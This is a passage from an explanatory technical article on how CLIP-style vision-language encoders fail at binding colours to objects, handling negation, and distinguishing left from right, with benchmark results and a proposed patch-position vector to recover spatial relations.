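All 22 encoders scored below the guessing level on CompoSET. NegCLIP beat CLIP by only 2.6 points, although its advantage was much larger on ARO. The encoders scored 17.2 to 52.4 percent when one object's colour changed, but 21 of them scored at most 5.8 percent when two objects exchanged colours. The exception, DreamLIP, scored 18.6 percent. It was trained on detailed descriptions of each image, which may have made binding attributes to objects more useful during training.

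Scores below guessing could arise because the encoders barely respond to the edit. This explanation is simpler than Delisle and Perona's, which is that the model has a systematic preference for the wrong combination. Suppose one caption scores 0.27 with both images and the other scores 0.26. The model then chooses the same caption for both images, gets one wrong and receives no credit. An encoder that did not respond to the edit at all would score zero rather than the guessing level of 16.7 percent, which assumes that all four similarities vary at random.

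### Negation

CLIP has even more trouble with "not" and "no". *Know-Thy-Not* (2026) cites a benchmark in which CLIP scored 82 percent on affirmative queries about the VOC2007 photographs and 3 percent on negated ones. A bag-of-words model would fail this way because "no dog" still contains "dog", so it matches pictures of dogs.

Like other single words, "not" barely changes a caption's embedding when it is added, according to *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026). The text encoder still processes negation to some extent. *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (2024) traces this processing to certain attention heads and finds the information spread over several token positions. But training offers few examples of negation, as only 0.7 percent of the captions in LAION-400M contain a negation word.

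One way to improve how CLIP handles negation, without training, is to remove the negated concept's direction from the text embedding. *Know-Thy-Not* describes this as diluting the concept rather than rejecting it. A search for "a park with no dog" stops favouring images with dogs, but it does not favour images of parks without them.

### Left and right

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, applied the distinction between missing and unused information to spatial relations. Mirroring a photograph exchanges left and right, so they compared the embedding $z(I)$ of an image with that of its mirror image $FI$:

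$$z^-(I)=\tfrac12\big(z(I)-z(FI)\big).$$

Any linear method that distinguishes a picture from its mirror image has to use this part of the embedding. In clean photographs of two objects, probes on it identified which object was on the left with 77 to 99 percent accuracy across ten encoders. Matching the photographs against captions that named the relation did not distinguish them from their mirror images. The researchers also searched a million captions for a pair whose difference in embedding would separate the two, but accuracy stayed near chance for nine of the encoders.

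Linear probes could not always recover this information from the ordinary embeddings. On cluttered photographs, they did no better than guessing. They also failed for nine of the ten encoders when the researchers pasted two objects onto a plain background and swapped their positions. The embeddings indicated almost perfectly whether the objects were side by side or one above the other, but not which object was in which position. The patch features still contained that information, so the encoder lost it when combining them into one vector.

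Mostajabdaveh and Zhou therefore store a second vector for each image,

$$X=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}x_j\,p_j ,$$

rescaled to length one. Here $p_j$ is the feature of patch $j$ in the joint space, computed for CLIP's vision transformers in the same way as in MaskCLIP, and $x_j$ runs from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right. For "a dog to the left of a sofa", they add a multiple of $X\cdot(t_{\text{sofa}}-t_{\text{dog}})$ to the usual similarity, where $t$ is the text embedding of each object's name. This term is positive when the patches that match "sofa" lie further right than those that match "dog", and it changes sign in the mirror image.

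In tests on a collection of 118,287 photographs, the original embeddings scored the correct image above images with the same kinds of object in the opposite arrangement 51 to 53 percent of the time. Adding the extra vector raised this to 81 to 96 percent. However, the method requires the two objects and their relation as input. With freely worded queries, an automatic parser extracted these from only 37 percent of the left-right queries, and average accuracy fell from 87 to 63 percent. In ordinary caption search on COCO, the extra vector also made results worse for the few captions to which it applied.

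Training on more captions about left and right did not teach CLIP to use the words correctly at the scale researchers tried. They trained 24 CLIP models from scratch on 373,528 annotated images, some of them with a true spatial relation in every caption. Average accuracy at using left and right stayed at 50 percent, and the embeddings of "left" and "right" still had a cosine similarity of 0.987. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) trained small models on one-dimensional toy images, and these did learn the relation and apply it to new pairs of objects. Contrastive training can therefore teach left and right, at least on data that simple.
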